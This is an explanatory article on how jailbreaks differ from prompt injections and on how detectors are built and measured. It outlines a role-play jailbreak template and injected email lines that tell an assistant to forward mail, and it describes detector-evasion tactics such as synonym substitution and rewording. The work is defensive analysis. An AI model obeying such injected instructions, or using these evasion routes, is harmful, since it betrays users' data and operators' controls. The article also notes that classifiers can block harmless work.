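# Why jailbreak detectors must generalise beyond known templates, and how they differ from prompt-injection classifiers

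## What are jailbreaks, prompt injections and detectors?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Chatbots, and assistants that read email or search the web for a user, are language models with some software around them.

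These systems take in everything as text, so people attack them with text. A *jailbreak* is an input, usually from the user, meant to make a model break rules that its developers trained or told it to keep. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions that someone plants in untrusted input so that an application's model follows them instead of, or as well as, doing its proper task. A *detector* is a component, separate from the model's own refusal behaviour, that scores an input or output and flags or blocks it.

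### How text reaches the model

A newly trained language model does not answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that receives a question about the capital of France and produces more questions about capitals. To change this, developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then collect comparisons between responses and train the model towards the kind that people preferred and away from the kind they rejected. Lambert mentions safety as an early, popular use of this second stage. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through such training rather than by checking them against a list, so a refusal is likely, but not certain, when a request resembles the harmful ones in the training data.

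Safety training is therefore already in the model's weights when a conversation starts. Everything else that steers the model arrives as text. The *system prompt* holds instructions from the operator, the company or developer that runs the application. The rest is the user's message and any material the application has fetched, such as a web page, an email or a search result. Software joins these into one string, with markers to show which role each part belongs to. Lambert prints the code for a typical version, which produces "a single flat token sequence".

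*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) sets this out formally. The input is $x = s \,\|\, u$, where $s$ is the trusted instruction text, $u$ is the untrusted text, and $\|$ means that the second follows the first. A function $E$ turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which the model uses in its computation. Each token comes from either trusted or untrusted text, but $E$ takes only the token as input, so the word "forward" gets the same embedding in the operator's instructions as in a stranger's email. The model can still pick up the difference from position and role markers, but that is again a learned tendency and doesn't guarantee separation. *ASIDE* (2025) cites experiments in which none of the tested models reliably separated instructions from data, and proposes giving instructions and data different embeddings.

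Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by passing user input in a form that the database never runs as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same solution here, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation between commands and input. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever rule out prompt injection completely.

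### One jailbreak and one injection

Here is the outline of a common kind of jailbreak, with the harmful part left out:

> [A story in which the assistant plays a character to whom no rules apply] + [a request that the model would normally refuse: removed]

According to Kumari in *Explained*, the aim is to get the model to treat the request as part of the role-play and not as something to refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the story the *exploit*, the part that defeats the model's rules, and the request the *payload*. In the paper's notation, the whole prompt is $e \,\|\, p$, exploit followed by payload.

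The distinction between exploit and payload matters because the exploit can be reused. Replacing the payload with a blank turns the exploit into a *template*, which anyone can copy and fill with a different harmful request. A template that works with almost any payload is a *universal* jailbreak. Piet and colleagues took 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks in 2023, and generated 3,000 jailbreak prompts from them by repeated sampling and by inserting payloads.

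Such templates still work on some models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from an AI security nonprofit, defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques and found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though its search may have missed some.

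Not every jailbreak can be divided this way. Some work only for the request they were written for. Others take place over a conversation, such as Crescendo, a technique Kumari describes that moves from harmless questions towards restricted content over several exchanges.

Now the injection. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them, from a stranger, looks like this:

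> [Ordinary text about a meeting] + [a line addressed to the assistant, telling it to forward the user's other mail to an outside address]

If the model follows that line, private mail leaves the account. The user typed nothing improper, and the attacker never had access to the assistant. Security researchers call this *indirect injection* because the instructions arrive in material the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in their CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them.

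Email assistants routinely forward mail, so there is no forbidden content here for safety training to catch. The problem is that the user didn't ask for the mail to be forwarded. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) defines the test as whether untrusted content is meant to cause an action outside the user's request. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections, but these two examples are clear cases.

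### Where a detector can sit

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak detectors, or "guardrails" in its terminology, sorts them by when they act. A detector *before the model* reads the prompt and can stop it before the model processes it. This works less well when the attacker has hidden the harmful request inside innocent-looking text. A detector *inside the model* examines internal quantities while the model processes the prompt, which requires access that customers of a closed commercial model do not have. A detector *on the output* reads the response. This is a good place to look because a successful jailbreak has produced something harmful by then, but waiting for the response can add delay.

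In applications that fetch material, a detector can also screen what is retrieved. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors that screen the results an agent gets back from its tools. Detectors placed elsewhere can miss the attack in the email example. One that screens only the user's prompt receives only a polite request for a summary. An output check for harmful content may also miss the attack, because a forwarded invoice isn't toxic.

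One reason to add a detector to a model that already refuses harmful requests is that the attacker then has two obstacles. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a jailbreak against a system with a detector succeeds only if both the detector lets the text through and the model still produces harmful content.

For new jailbreaks, the main reason to use a separate detector is that an operator can retrain a small classifier much more often than a frontier model. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so according to Piet and colleagues its safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks. Their classifier started from a model with about 3 billion parameters, and they retrained it weekly in their main experiments.

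A separate detector can also apply the operator's own rules. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* (2026) points out that material suitable for a cybersecurity tool could do harm on a mental health platform. Shieldstral is a *guard model*, a language model trained to label text against a safety policy. Its operators write that policy themselves as plain yes-or-no questions.

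Detectors can block harmless text by mistake, and frequent updates do not always reduce these errors. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism of the classifiers that restrict the use of Claude Fable 5 for building frontier language models, Anthropic warned that users might see more such errors while it refined the classifiers against new threats.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a *score*, a number that is higher the more a text looks like an attack. Shieldstral outputs a single token in response to its question, and the software turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between zero and one. The operator picks a *threshold* and blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so the same detector can give very different results at different thresholds.

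Three ratios describe what happens at a given threshold:

- The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The attacks it misses make up the false-negative rate.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks.

The detection rate depends on what counts as an attack. One detector that Piet and colleagues built flags 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response from the model, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, with a false-positive rate of 1% in both cases. The false-positive rate depends on what counts as one input. If an agent reads twenty tool results during a task, a false-positive rate of 1% per result means that about 18% of innocent tasks will trigger at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

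The *AUC* measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

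A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no attacks at a low false-positive rate. If 1% of harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack, the AUC is 0.99. But any threshold strict enough to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1% sits among that top 1% of harmless prompts, above all the attacks, so the detector catches nothing. If instead 1% of attacks score below every harmless prompt and the rest score above, the AUC is again 0.99, but the detector can catch 99% of attacks with no false positives. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates ranking and blocking separately.

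### Why the false-positive rate has to be so low

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% flags 950 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. In total, it flags 10,940 prompts, of which about 9% are jailbreaks.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
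| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and $t$ and $f$ are the true- and false-positive rates,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ dominates. People often overlook how much harmless traffic a 1% false-positive rate applies to, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which cites Axelsson on the fallacy, describes encountering it with a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. The paper recommends accepting the false alarms and having human analysts sort through the alerts, since a detector that raised fewer alarms might miss real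 attacks. That is reasonable when alarms go to an analyst, but a false alarm that blocks a chatbot's reply affects the user immediately.

The table assumes a true-positive rate of 95% throughout, which is generous because a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of data and did not retrain caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 95.8% at 0.1%. On the imaginary million prompts, the stricter setting would let through 22 more jailbreaks and wrongly flag 8,991 fewer harmless prompts.

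Precision on a published test set is a poor guide to precision in real traffic, because test sets contain a much higher proportion of attacks. The *JailbreaksOverTime* dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of about 95% on that dataset, compared with 9% on the million prompts. The F1 score, a common summary that combines precision with recall, has the same problem. The true- and false-positive rates do not depend on the proportion of attacks.

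A detector's true-positive and false-positive rates both depend on its threshold, so detectors should be compared at the same false-positive rate. Most operators should prefer a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1% to one that catches 95% with a false-positive rate of 1%. Piet and colleagues report true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports them at 1%.

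Even then, the numbers tend to be optimistic. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Small test sets also make low false-alarm rates hard to measure. One of the harmless sets in that evaluation contains 339 tool outputs, so a single false alarm amounts to 0.3%, and the set is too small to show whether a detector meets a target of 0.1%.

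## How does talking a model out of its rules differ from slipping it new instructions?

Calculating a detector's error rate requires every test input to be labelled as an attack or as harmless. A person can usually label a jailbreak by checking the text against a list of things the model must not do. For a prompt injection, the text alone is often not enough, because the same sentence can be an attack or an ordinary instruction depending on where it appears.

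### Attackers, victims and broken rules

In a typical jailbreak the attacker is the user, and in an indirect injection it is a third party. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes *query access*, which lets an attacker send prompts to the model, from *resource control*, which lets an attacker edit documents or web pages that the model takes in.

The victims usually differ as well. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they asked for, and any harm falls mostly on other people. NIST points out that the victim of indirect injection is often the user.

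These are only tendencies, so they can't define the terms. A stranger can put a jailbreak in a web page, and a user can insert instructions into an application that should treat their text as data. In the second case, the victim may be whoever runs the application.

The kind of rule an attack breaks is a firmer basis for telling jailbreaks from injections. A jailbreak gets the model to break a rule about what it may produce or do, while an injection gets it to break a rule about whose instructions count. The source of the text therefore matters much more for injections. If a chatbot's policy forbids instructions for making weapons, a request for them is against the policy whether it comes from the user, a web page or an email. An order to forward some mail breaks a rule only if it comes from someone without the authority to give it.

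### Where the terms came from

Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) credits Riley Goodside with first publicising prompt injection, in 2022, and Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, with naming it. The company Preamble discovered it independently but did not publicise its findings at first.

In the early attacks, the attacker was the user. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes experiments from 2022 in which Perez and Ribeiro attacked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 by putting commands in the part of an application's prompt where the developer expected ordinary user input. They distinguished two goals: *goal hijacking*, which replaces the application's task with the attacker's, and *prompt leaking*, which gets the model to print the developer's prompt. They also found that models were highly sensitive to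 delimiters, the symbols that separate pieces of text. That makes sense if the attack works by blurring the line between the developer's text and the user's.

Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection a year later in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In this kind of attack, the instructions come from someone other than the person using the application. In one test, they delivered the attack in stages, placing the first instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and tying a second to a particular search query. In another, they put the instructions in an image.

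People were also using "prompt injection" for jailbreaks. Schulhoff (2024) wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, in February 2024, that he had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. He had found no agreed definitions when he wrote the paper about HackAPrompt, a public competition he ran in attacking language models. Willison (2024) complained about the same confusion a month later.

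*Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, which distinguish the two attacks by how the application builds its prompt. Jailbreaks are attempts to subvert the safety filters inside the model. Prompt injections, which he named after SQL injection attacks on databases, target applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. Willison says an attack is not prompt injection if nothing joins trusted and untrusted text.

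This test is better at ruling injection out than at confirming it. If someone sends a role-play story and a harmful request to a model with no other instructions in its input, that isn't injection, because the story has no instructions to displace. But most commercial chatbots have a system prompt, so typing the same story into one of them also joins untrusted text to trusted text. Learn Prompting goes too far the other way by describing jailbreaking as coercing a model "without any developer instructions", which, taken literally, would mean nobody can jailbreak a chatbot that has a system prompt.

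A more practical version of Willison's test asks whether the attack depends on combining trusted and untrusted text. The role-play story has the same purpose with or without a system prompt. A line in an email telling an assistant to forward the mail would be pointless if the assistant weren't working for someone other than the attacker.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead bases the distinction on disguise: a jailbreak disguises a malicious prompt as a benign one, while an injection disguises user input as system-level instructions. This fits many attacks, but some injections use little disguise. Willison describes a 2024 demonstration by Johann Rehberger against Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic system that operates a desktop computer. The web page simply contained a request for the computer to download a file and launch it.

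### Broader classifications and their uses

Many developers first meet these terms through OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection as any case where prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which is broad enough to include jailbreaking. According to a Real Python glossary entry, OWASP describes jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection in which the attacker's inputs make the model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

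OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August. According to a summary by the software company Respan (2026), the new edition classifies jailbreaking as a subset of *direct* injection, where the input comes from the user or someone with the user's access. That scheme has no obvious category for a jailbreak that a stranger plants on a web page.

OWASP's grouping suits a developer working through a checklist, because it puts all of these risks under one heading and is a reminder that anything the model reads can change what it does. It is much less useful for choosing a detector. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but the category includes jailbreaks, so an operator can't tell from the ranking which of the two to worry about. Pillar Security, which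 sells its own products, complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without saying whether that covers jailbreaks, direct injection or indirect injection.

NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first classifies these attacks by the attacker's position. In a *direct prompting attack*, the attacker is the main user. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output, and *direct prompt injection* as one in which the application appends the user's instructions to higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt. Under these definitions the two overlap, but neither contains the other. Jailbreaking a model with no system prompt is not injection, while a user who extracts a system prompt has carried out an injection but not necessarily a jailbreak. Indirect injection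 is a separate class, which requires the attacker to control a resource that the model reads.

This scheme is more useful for planning defences, because an operator can go through everything the assistant reads and ask who can edit it. Willison's distinction helps in deciding who should fix the problem. A jailbreak is primarily a failure of the model's safety training, while an injection is also a failure of the application, which made it possible for a stranger's text to act as an instruction.

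### One sentence, four situations

Take the sentence "Forward the invoice to accounts", and an assistant that can read and send a user's mail.

If the user types the sentence, it is a legitimate order and the assistant should carry it out.

Now suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one of the messages contains the sentence. A fraudster has attached a fake invoice and wants the assistant to forward it, so that the accounts department receives it from a colleague's address. This is an injection, although its wording is harmless.

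A real supplier might write the same sentence to the user as an ordinary email request, which wouldn't be an attack. The assistant still shouldn't forward anything, because the user only asked for a summary. It should mention the request and leave the decision to the user.

Finally, the user might say, "Do whatever the supplier needs." Now the user has authorised the forwarding, even though the instruction comes from an email.

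The right label therefore depends on the channel, the task, and the sender's intent, which no detector can observe directly. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) suggest that a detector should reason about who the instruction addresses, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action. An assistant that checked only whether the user asked for the action would behave correctly in all four situations, even if it couldn't tell the fraudster's email from the supplier's. A detector that blocks emails has a harder job, because it must tell the two apart or it will block a real supplier.

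### Jailbreak, injection, both or neither

An input can be a jailbreak, an injection, both or neither:

| | Text meant to get the model past a content rule | Text with no such purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted material gives the model an order | Both: a web page contains a role-play story meant to make a browsing assistant write prohibited material | Injection only: a fraudster plants the invoice sentence in an email |
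| The order comes from the user, who is entitled to give orders | Jailbreak only: a user types the role-play story into a chatbot | Neither: the user types the invoice sentence |

Moving a text from the user's message into an email can change its row but not its column. The invoice sentence appears in both right-hand cells, so its wording alone doesn't determine which one applies. The role-play story counts as a jailbreak in either row.

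IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that attackers can use an injection to deliver a jailbreak, or use jailbreaking tactics to help an injection succeed. For example, a model might refuse an injected order to send abusive messages to the user's contacts, so the attacker might add a role-play story to overcome the refusal.

A prompt can be harmful without being a jailbreak or a prompt injection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats plain harmful requests, which make no attempt to get round the model's rules, as a separate category. An operator will probably want to block these too.

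### When a user overrides the system prompt

The hardest case to classify as jailbreaking or prompt injection is when a user gets an application to ignore its developer's instructions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* gives the example of an assistant set up by its system prompt to help people learn English. A user tells it to ignore those instructions and gets it to produce fake news.

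Most of the definitions above class a user's attempt to override the system prompt as an injection. Willison's does because it counts user input as untrusted. Under NIST's scheme, the attempt is a direct prompt injection, and also a jailbreak if the user aimed to get round restrictions on output. But Fomin describes prompt injection as exploiting an agent's inability to tell trusted user instructions from untrusted data. That definition treats the user as trusted, so overriding the system prompt looks more like a jailbreak.

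Some of this disagreement goes away once the application's design is clear. Learn Prompting describes a website that inserts a visitor's description of a person into a prompt asking for a book recommendation. The description is supposed to be data, so entering a command there is prompt injection. In a chat with an English tutor chatbot, users are supposed to give instructions, within limits the operator sets. Getting the chatbot past those limits is closer to a jailbreak, although they are set in the system prompt and not in the model's training. Many applications have both a chat and form fields, and for those the choice of term will stay somewhat arbitrary.

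Whether an attempt is called a jailbreak or a prompt injection, a detector needs the system prompt to judge it. A request for an invented news story might be fine for a fiction-writing assistant but not allowed for an English tutor.

### What a classifier can't get from the text

To a first approximation, a jailbreak label is a function $J(x, P)$ of the text $x$ and the content policy $P$. An injection label is a function $I(x, c, T)$ of the text, the channel $c$ through which it arrived, and the task $T$ that the user or operator assigned.

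The jailbreak formula is a simplification, since policies differ between operators and a technique such as Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation. But an operator can write a policy once and apply it to every input, while the task can change with each request.

Now consider a classifier that receives only $x$. Let $q(x)$ be the share of occurrences of a given text that are attacks. The classifier gives the same score each time, so at a fixed threshold it either flags every occurrence or flags none. Its error rate on that text is at least

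$$\min\big(q(x),\, 1 - q(x)\big).$$

Suppose the invoice sentence appears 1,000 times in the traffic the classifier screens, and 30 of those are injections. Flagging the sentence blocks 970 harmless messages, and not flagging it misses all 30 attacks. More training data wouldn't help, because the information that separates the cases is not in the sentence. If $q(x)$ is close to 0 or 1, however, the text alone is almost enough to classify the message.

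Operators can supply some of the missing information by choosing where to put the detector. If it screens only retrieved emails, it doesn't have to handle sentences typed by the user. It still has no access to what the user asked for, though some injection classifiers do take the task as an input. Fomin points out that guard models that accept only text can't take in the tool schema, which describes what an agent's tools do. He considers the schema necessary for detecting attacks on agents.

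### Injections that give themselves away

The argument above matters in practice only if a good share of real injections look like ordinary text, and many don't. *LLMail-Inject* is useful for checking this because people wrote the attacks by hand. In a public challenge, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to send a message its user had not requested. They knew which defences they faced and could revise their attacks.

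The top-ranked teams often forged the markers that separate one role's text from another's. People don't write these markers in ordinary messages, so a text classifier has a good chance of catching them without any context. Simple templates are also easy to catch. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that attacks on AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark that uses such templates, succeeded only 8% of the time against a basic text classifier.

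Attacks that avoid detection also seem less likely to work. In the first phase of the challenge, about 19% of the emails that the defences detected triggered the assistant's email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Part of that gap may come from TaskTracker, one of the detectors. It is a probe that measures how the model's internal activations change when it reads the email, so it may be more likely to fire when the model is about to follow the email's instructions.

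Other successful attacks read like everyday mail. One is a chatty note from a supposed friend who needs an overdue confirmation sent to a contact and promises pizza in return. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors again on the attacks that had triggered the tool:

| Detector | First phase (25,323 attacks) | Second phase (3,688 attacks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft text classifier, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
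| Microsoft text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Generalist judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The generalist judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to flag injections. None of the three raised a false alarm on the organisers' synthetic harmless emails. The organisers had blocked close copies of earlier attacks for the second phase, which may be one reason the text classifiers did worse on it.

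These figures don't establish Abdelnabi and colleagues' conclusion, though it is reasonable, that text classifiers may not be able to tell attacks from the instructions that real emails usually contain, and that detectors should use context. The user in the challenge only asked for summaries or for information on a set topic, and never wanted a message sent. With so little variation in the context, the differences between hostile and harmless emails must have been mostly in the text. The friend's note, for instance, asks the reader to use a "tool", which is an odd thing to write to a person. The judge picked up on these differences, which the classifiers often missed. So the classifiers seem to have failed more because they read the text poorly than because they lacked information about the task.

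A fairer test of the argument would include users who sometimes do want such messages sent, and harmless mail full of real requests. The judge made no errors on synthetic emails, but that is weak evidence of how well it would handle these cases.

In an example Fomin takes from InjecAgent, a dataset of injections against agents, a user asks for the details of a laptop. The product description that comes back contains a polite request to email the user's search history to an outside address. The request would be legitimate if the user had typed it. But a classifier that reads the whole tool result has a strong clue, since product descriptions don't normally contain requests for anyone's search history. The attacker could remove the clue by asking for something a shopping assistant might plausibly do.

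Better-defended models may lead attackers to disguise injections as part of the user's task. In the challenge, Microsoft's Phi-3 was vulnerable to direct instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others, and attacks on it had to look like part of the task. If newer models follow the same pattern, more of the injections that still work will have little in their wording that a text-only classifier can catch.

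## How are jailbreak detectors built?

A jailbreak usually contains more for a detector to recognise than an injection does, because it has to include something that gets past the model's rules. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), which describes Meta's open-source security tools for AI agents, calls common jailbreak techniques explicit and repetitive, with more regular wording and structure than attacks that simply give an agent a new goal.

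Some detectors check for wording that resembles earlier attacks, and others check for a harmful request. A few check for side effects of an attack, such as a change in the model's answer when a few characters of the prompt are altered. The designs below are ordered roughly from most to least dependent on examples of earlier attacks.

Wang and colleagues classify detectors by technique as rule-based, model-based (using a trained classifier or a statistic) or LLM-based. These classes give a reasonable idea of how much computation a detector needs, but not of how well it will handle a new attack. For example, perplexity checks and fine-tuned text encoders both count as model-based, but only the encoders learn from examples of jailbreaks.

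We can compare the designs using the earlier role-play jailbreak, with its story $e$ and prohibited request $p$, assuming the story is a well-known template that people have been copying for months.

### Form and content

A detector can look for the *form* of an attack, meaning text that tries to defeat the model's rules, or for harmful *content*, meaning a request for prohibited material or a response that contains it. The role-play jailbreak has both, so it's easy to treat these as one task. They come apart when the exploit and the payload appear separately. Let $p_0$ be a harmless question about baking bread. Perfect detectors of each kind would do the following:

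| Input | Form detector | Content detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story and prohibited request, $e \,\|\, p$ | Flags | Flags |
| Prohibited request alone, $p$ | Passes | Flags |
| Story and bread question, $e \,\|\, p_0$ | Flags | Passes |
| Bread question alone, $p_0$ | Passes | Passes |

Missing the bare request is often tolerable because the model will probably refuse it anyway. The story with the bread question does no harm, but its sender may be testing a template, so an operator who monitors for misuse would want it flagged. An operator who only cares about harmful answers would count that flag as a false alarm.

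Meta's Prompt Guard detects jailbreaks by their form. According to the model card for the current version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to work.

Test results are easy to misread if the test and the detector have different targets. Wang and colleagues found that the first version of Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks in one sample and none of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. The Bengali prompts exploit models' weaker safety training in that language, so they don't need a story or an order to ignore the rules. Meta also did not evaluate the detector in Bengali. Missing these prompts is a serious gap for an operator who expected a content filter, but it is not clearly a failure at the task Meta set.

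### Phrase rules and stored attacks

The simplest detector is a list of phrases or regular expressions, which are patterns that match many similar strings. The software blocks any prompt that matches an entry on the list. This takes almost no computing power, and an operator can see exactly which rule fired. A rule written from the role-play template will catch every copy that keeps the relevant phrase, whatever the payload, but replacing the phrase with a synonym or translating it gets past the rule.

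Similarity search is more tolerant. A model converts the prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $v(x)$ that roughly represents its meaning. The detector compares this with the stored attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and flags the prompt if

$$\max_i \cos\big(v(x), v(a_i)\big) \ge \tau,$$

where the cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and $\tau$ is the threshold. The cost is one run of the embedding model and a search through the store. A copy of the template with some synonyms should still land near the original. An attack with a new idea behind it probably won't, and lowering $\tau$ to catch it would also catch more ordinary fiction. A long payload could cause trouble too, since $v(x)$ represents the whole prompt and not just the exploit.

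*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reviewed widely used open-source injection detectors and found that all of them relied on some combination of phrase rules, similarity search and fine-tuned classifiers. The paper tries a method between phrase rules and similarity search, borrowed from biology, where it is used to find matching stretches in two sequences. The method lines up part of the prompt with a stored attack phrase and gives partial credit for synonyms. Adding it to the phrase rules raised the F1 score on a public set of injections from 0.033 to 0.378, but also raised the false-positive rate on 339 harmless prompts from 0.9% to 3.8%.

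The improvement disappeared when the attacker knew which synonyms earned credit, with detections falling from 19 out of 20 to none. The software's developer ran these tests, which were small and used injections. But the matching works the same way on jailbreaks, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to evade there.

### Fine-tuned text encoders

Developers can build a jailbreak detector from a text encoder, a language model that represents a passage as numbers instead of continuing it. They add a small output layer and train both the encoder and the layer on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The detector can then pick up combinations of features that nobody wrote down as a rule.

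Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024. It is built on mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft. The "86M" in the model's full name, Prompt Guard 86M, covers only the main network. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* lists 86 million parameters for that network and another 192 million for the word embeddings, or about 278 million in total, which is still small enough to run without a graphics processor.

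Meta trained its detector on harmless web text, user prompts and instructions, along with public collections of jailbreaks and injections. It added synthetic injections, as well as attacks that its testers had developed against earlier versions.

Prompt Guard processes at most 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words. Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. The detector scores each segment separately, so it never processes the beginning and end of a long story together and could miss an exploit that is recognisable only from the whole text.

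The first version has three labels:

- *Jailbreak* covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training.
- *Injection* covers commands that seem out of place, or instructions addressed to a language model.
- *Benign* covers everything else.

The idea was to treat users and third parties differently. Users are supposed to give instructions, so an operator would filter their messages on the jailbreak probability alone. Web pages and tool results shouldn't contain instructions, so the operator would add the two attack probabilities together:

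$$s_{\text{user}} = P(\text{jailbreak}), \qquad s_{\text{third party}} = P(\text{injection}) + P(\text{jailbreak}).$$

Version 2, from 2025, has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta explains on the new model card that it found the injection objective "too broad to be useful". Chennabasappa and colleagues report that trying to detect every attempt to redirect the model caused too many false positives when the classifier had no information about the user's intent or the application's goals. The invoice sentence is hard to classify for the same reason.

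Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls the change a simplification, but Meta also narrowed what the detector looks for. The first card's examples of injections include a line on a web page asking the assistant to recommend one product over all others. Under the second card's definition, that line is benign because it doesn't explicitly try to override anything. An injection that tells the model to disregard its instructions still counts as malicious, which is why Meta says version 2 detects both kinds of attack.

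Meta also changed the training in version 2 to penalise overconfidence about harmless examples. A classifier can become extremely confident about the harmless examples in its training data by learning their peculiarities, and then misjudge unfamiliar harmless text. On Meta's private test of unfamiliar English data, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% in version 1 to 97.5% in version 2, while the AUC only rose from 0.987 to 0.998. (Chennabasappa and colleagues print 0.998 as 0.98, perhaps with a digit missing.) Version 1 thus ranked prompts well overall but caught few attacks at a strict threshold.

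Meta says version 2 improved because it now reliably gives the highest scores to prompts that resemble known attacks. So it still depends on resemblance, though it can recognise looser matches than a phrase rule can.

Scanning 512 tokens takes 92.4 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100 processor. A smaller model with 22 million parameters takes 19.3 milliseconds, but does worse in languages other than English because its base encoder had no multilingual training. NVIDIA offers another jailbreak classifier, and its *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* cites research on an approach that needs less computation, which keeps an existing embedding model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. Wang and colleagues list that classifier as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

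An encoder trained on many role-play templates should flag the example easily. Meta says that complicated prompts that can beat a model's safety training tend to be easier for its small classifier to detect. Everything an attacker adds to overcome that training also gives the classifier more to detect. The classifier is more likely to miss an attack that works without the familiar features. Anyone can also download Prompt Guard and test rewordings against it in private, a risk Meta acknowledges.

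### Probes on internal activations

The same kind of training works on the protected model's own activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer for the last token of the prompt, a simple probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that jailbreaks score high and harmless prompts score low. The assumption is that the activations contain information about the attack even when the model goes on to comply. Wang and colleagues mention HSF, which replaces the single weighted sum with a small neural network, and JBShield, which compares the activations for jailbreaks with those for harmless prompts.

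Whether a probe detects form or content depends on its training examples. If the training set contrasts role-play jailbreaks with short everyday questions, the probe might learn to recognise harmful requests, stories or long prompts. In each case it would correctly flag a familiar template such as the example, so a test on known attacks wouldn't reveal which of these it had learned. Adding harmless stories and bare harmful requests to the training set would make story form and length less useful as cues.

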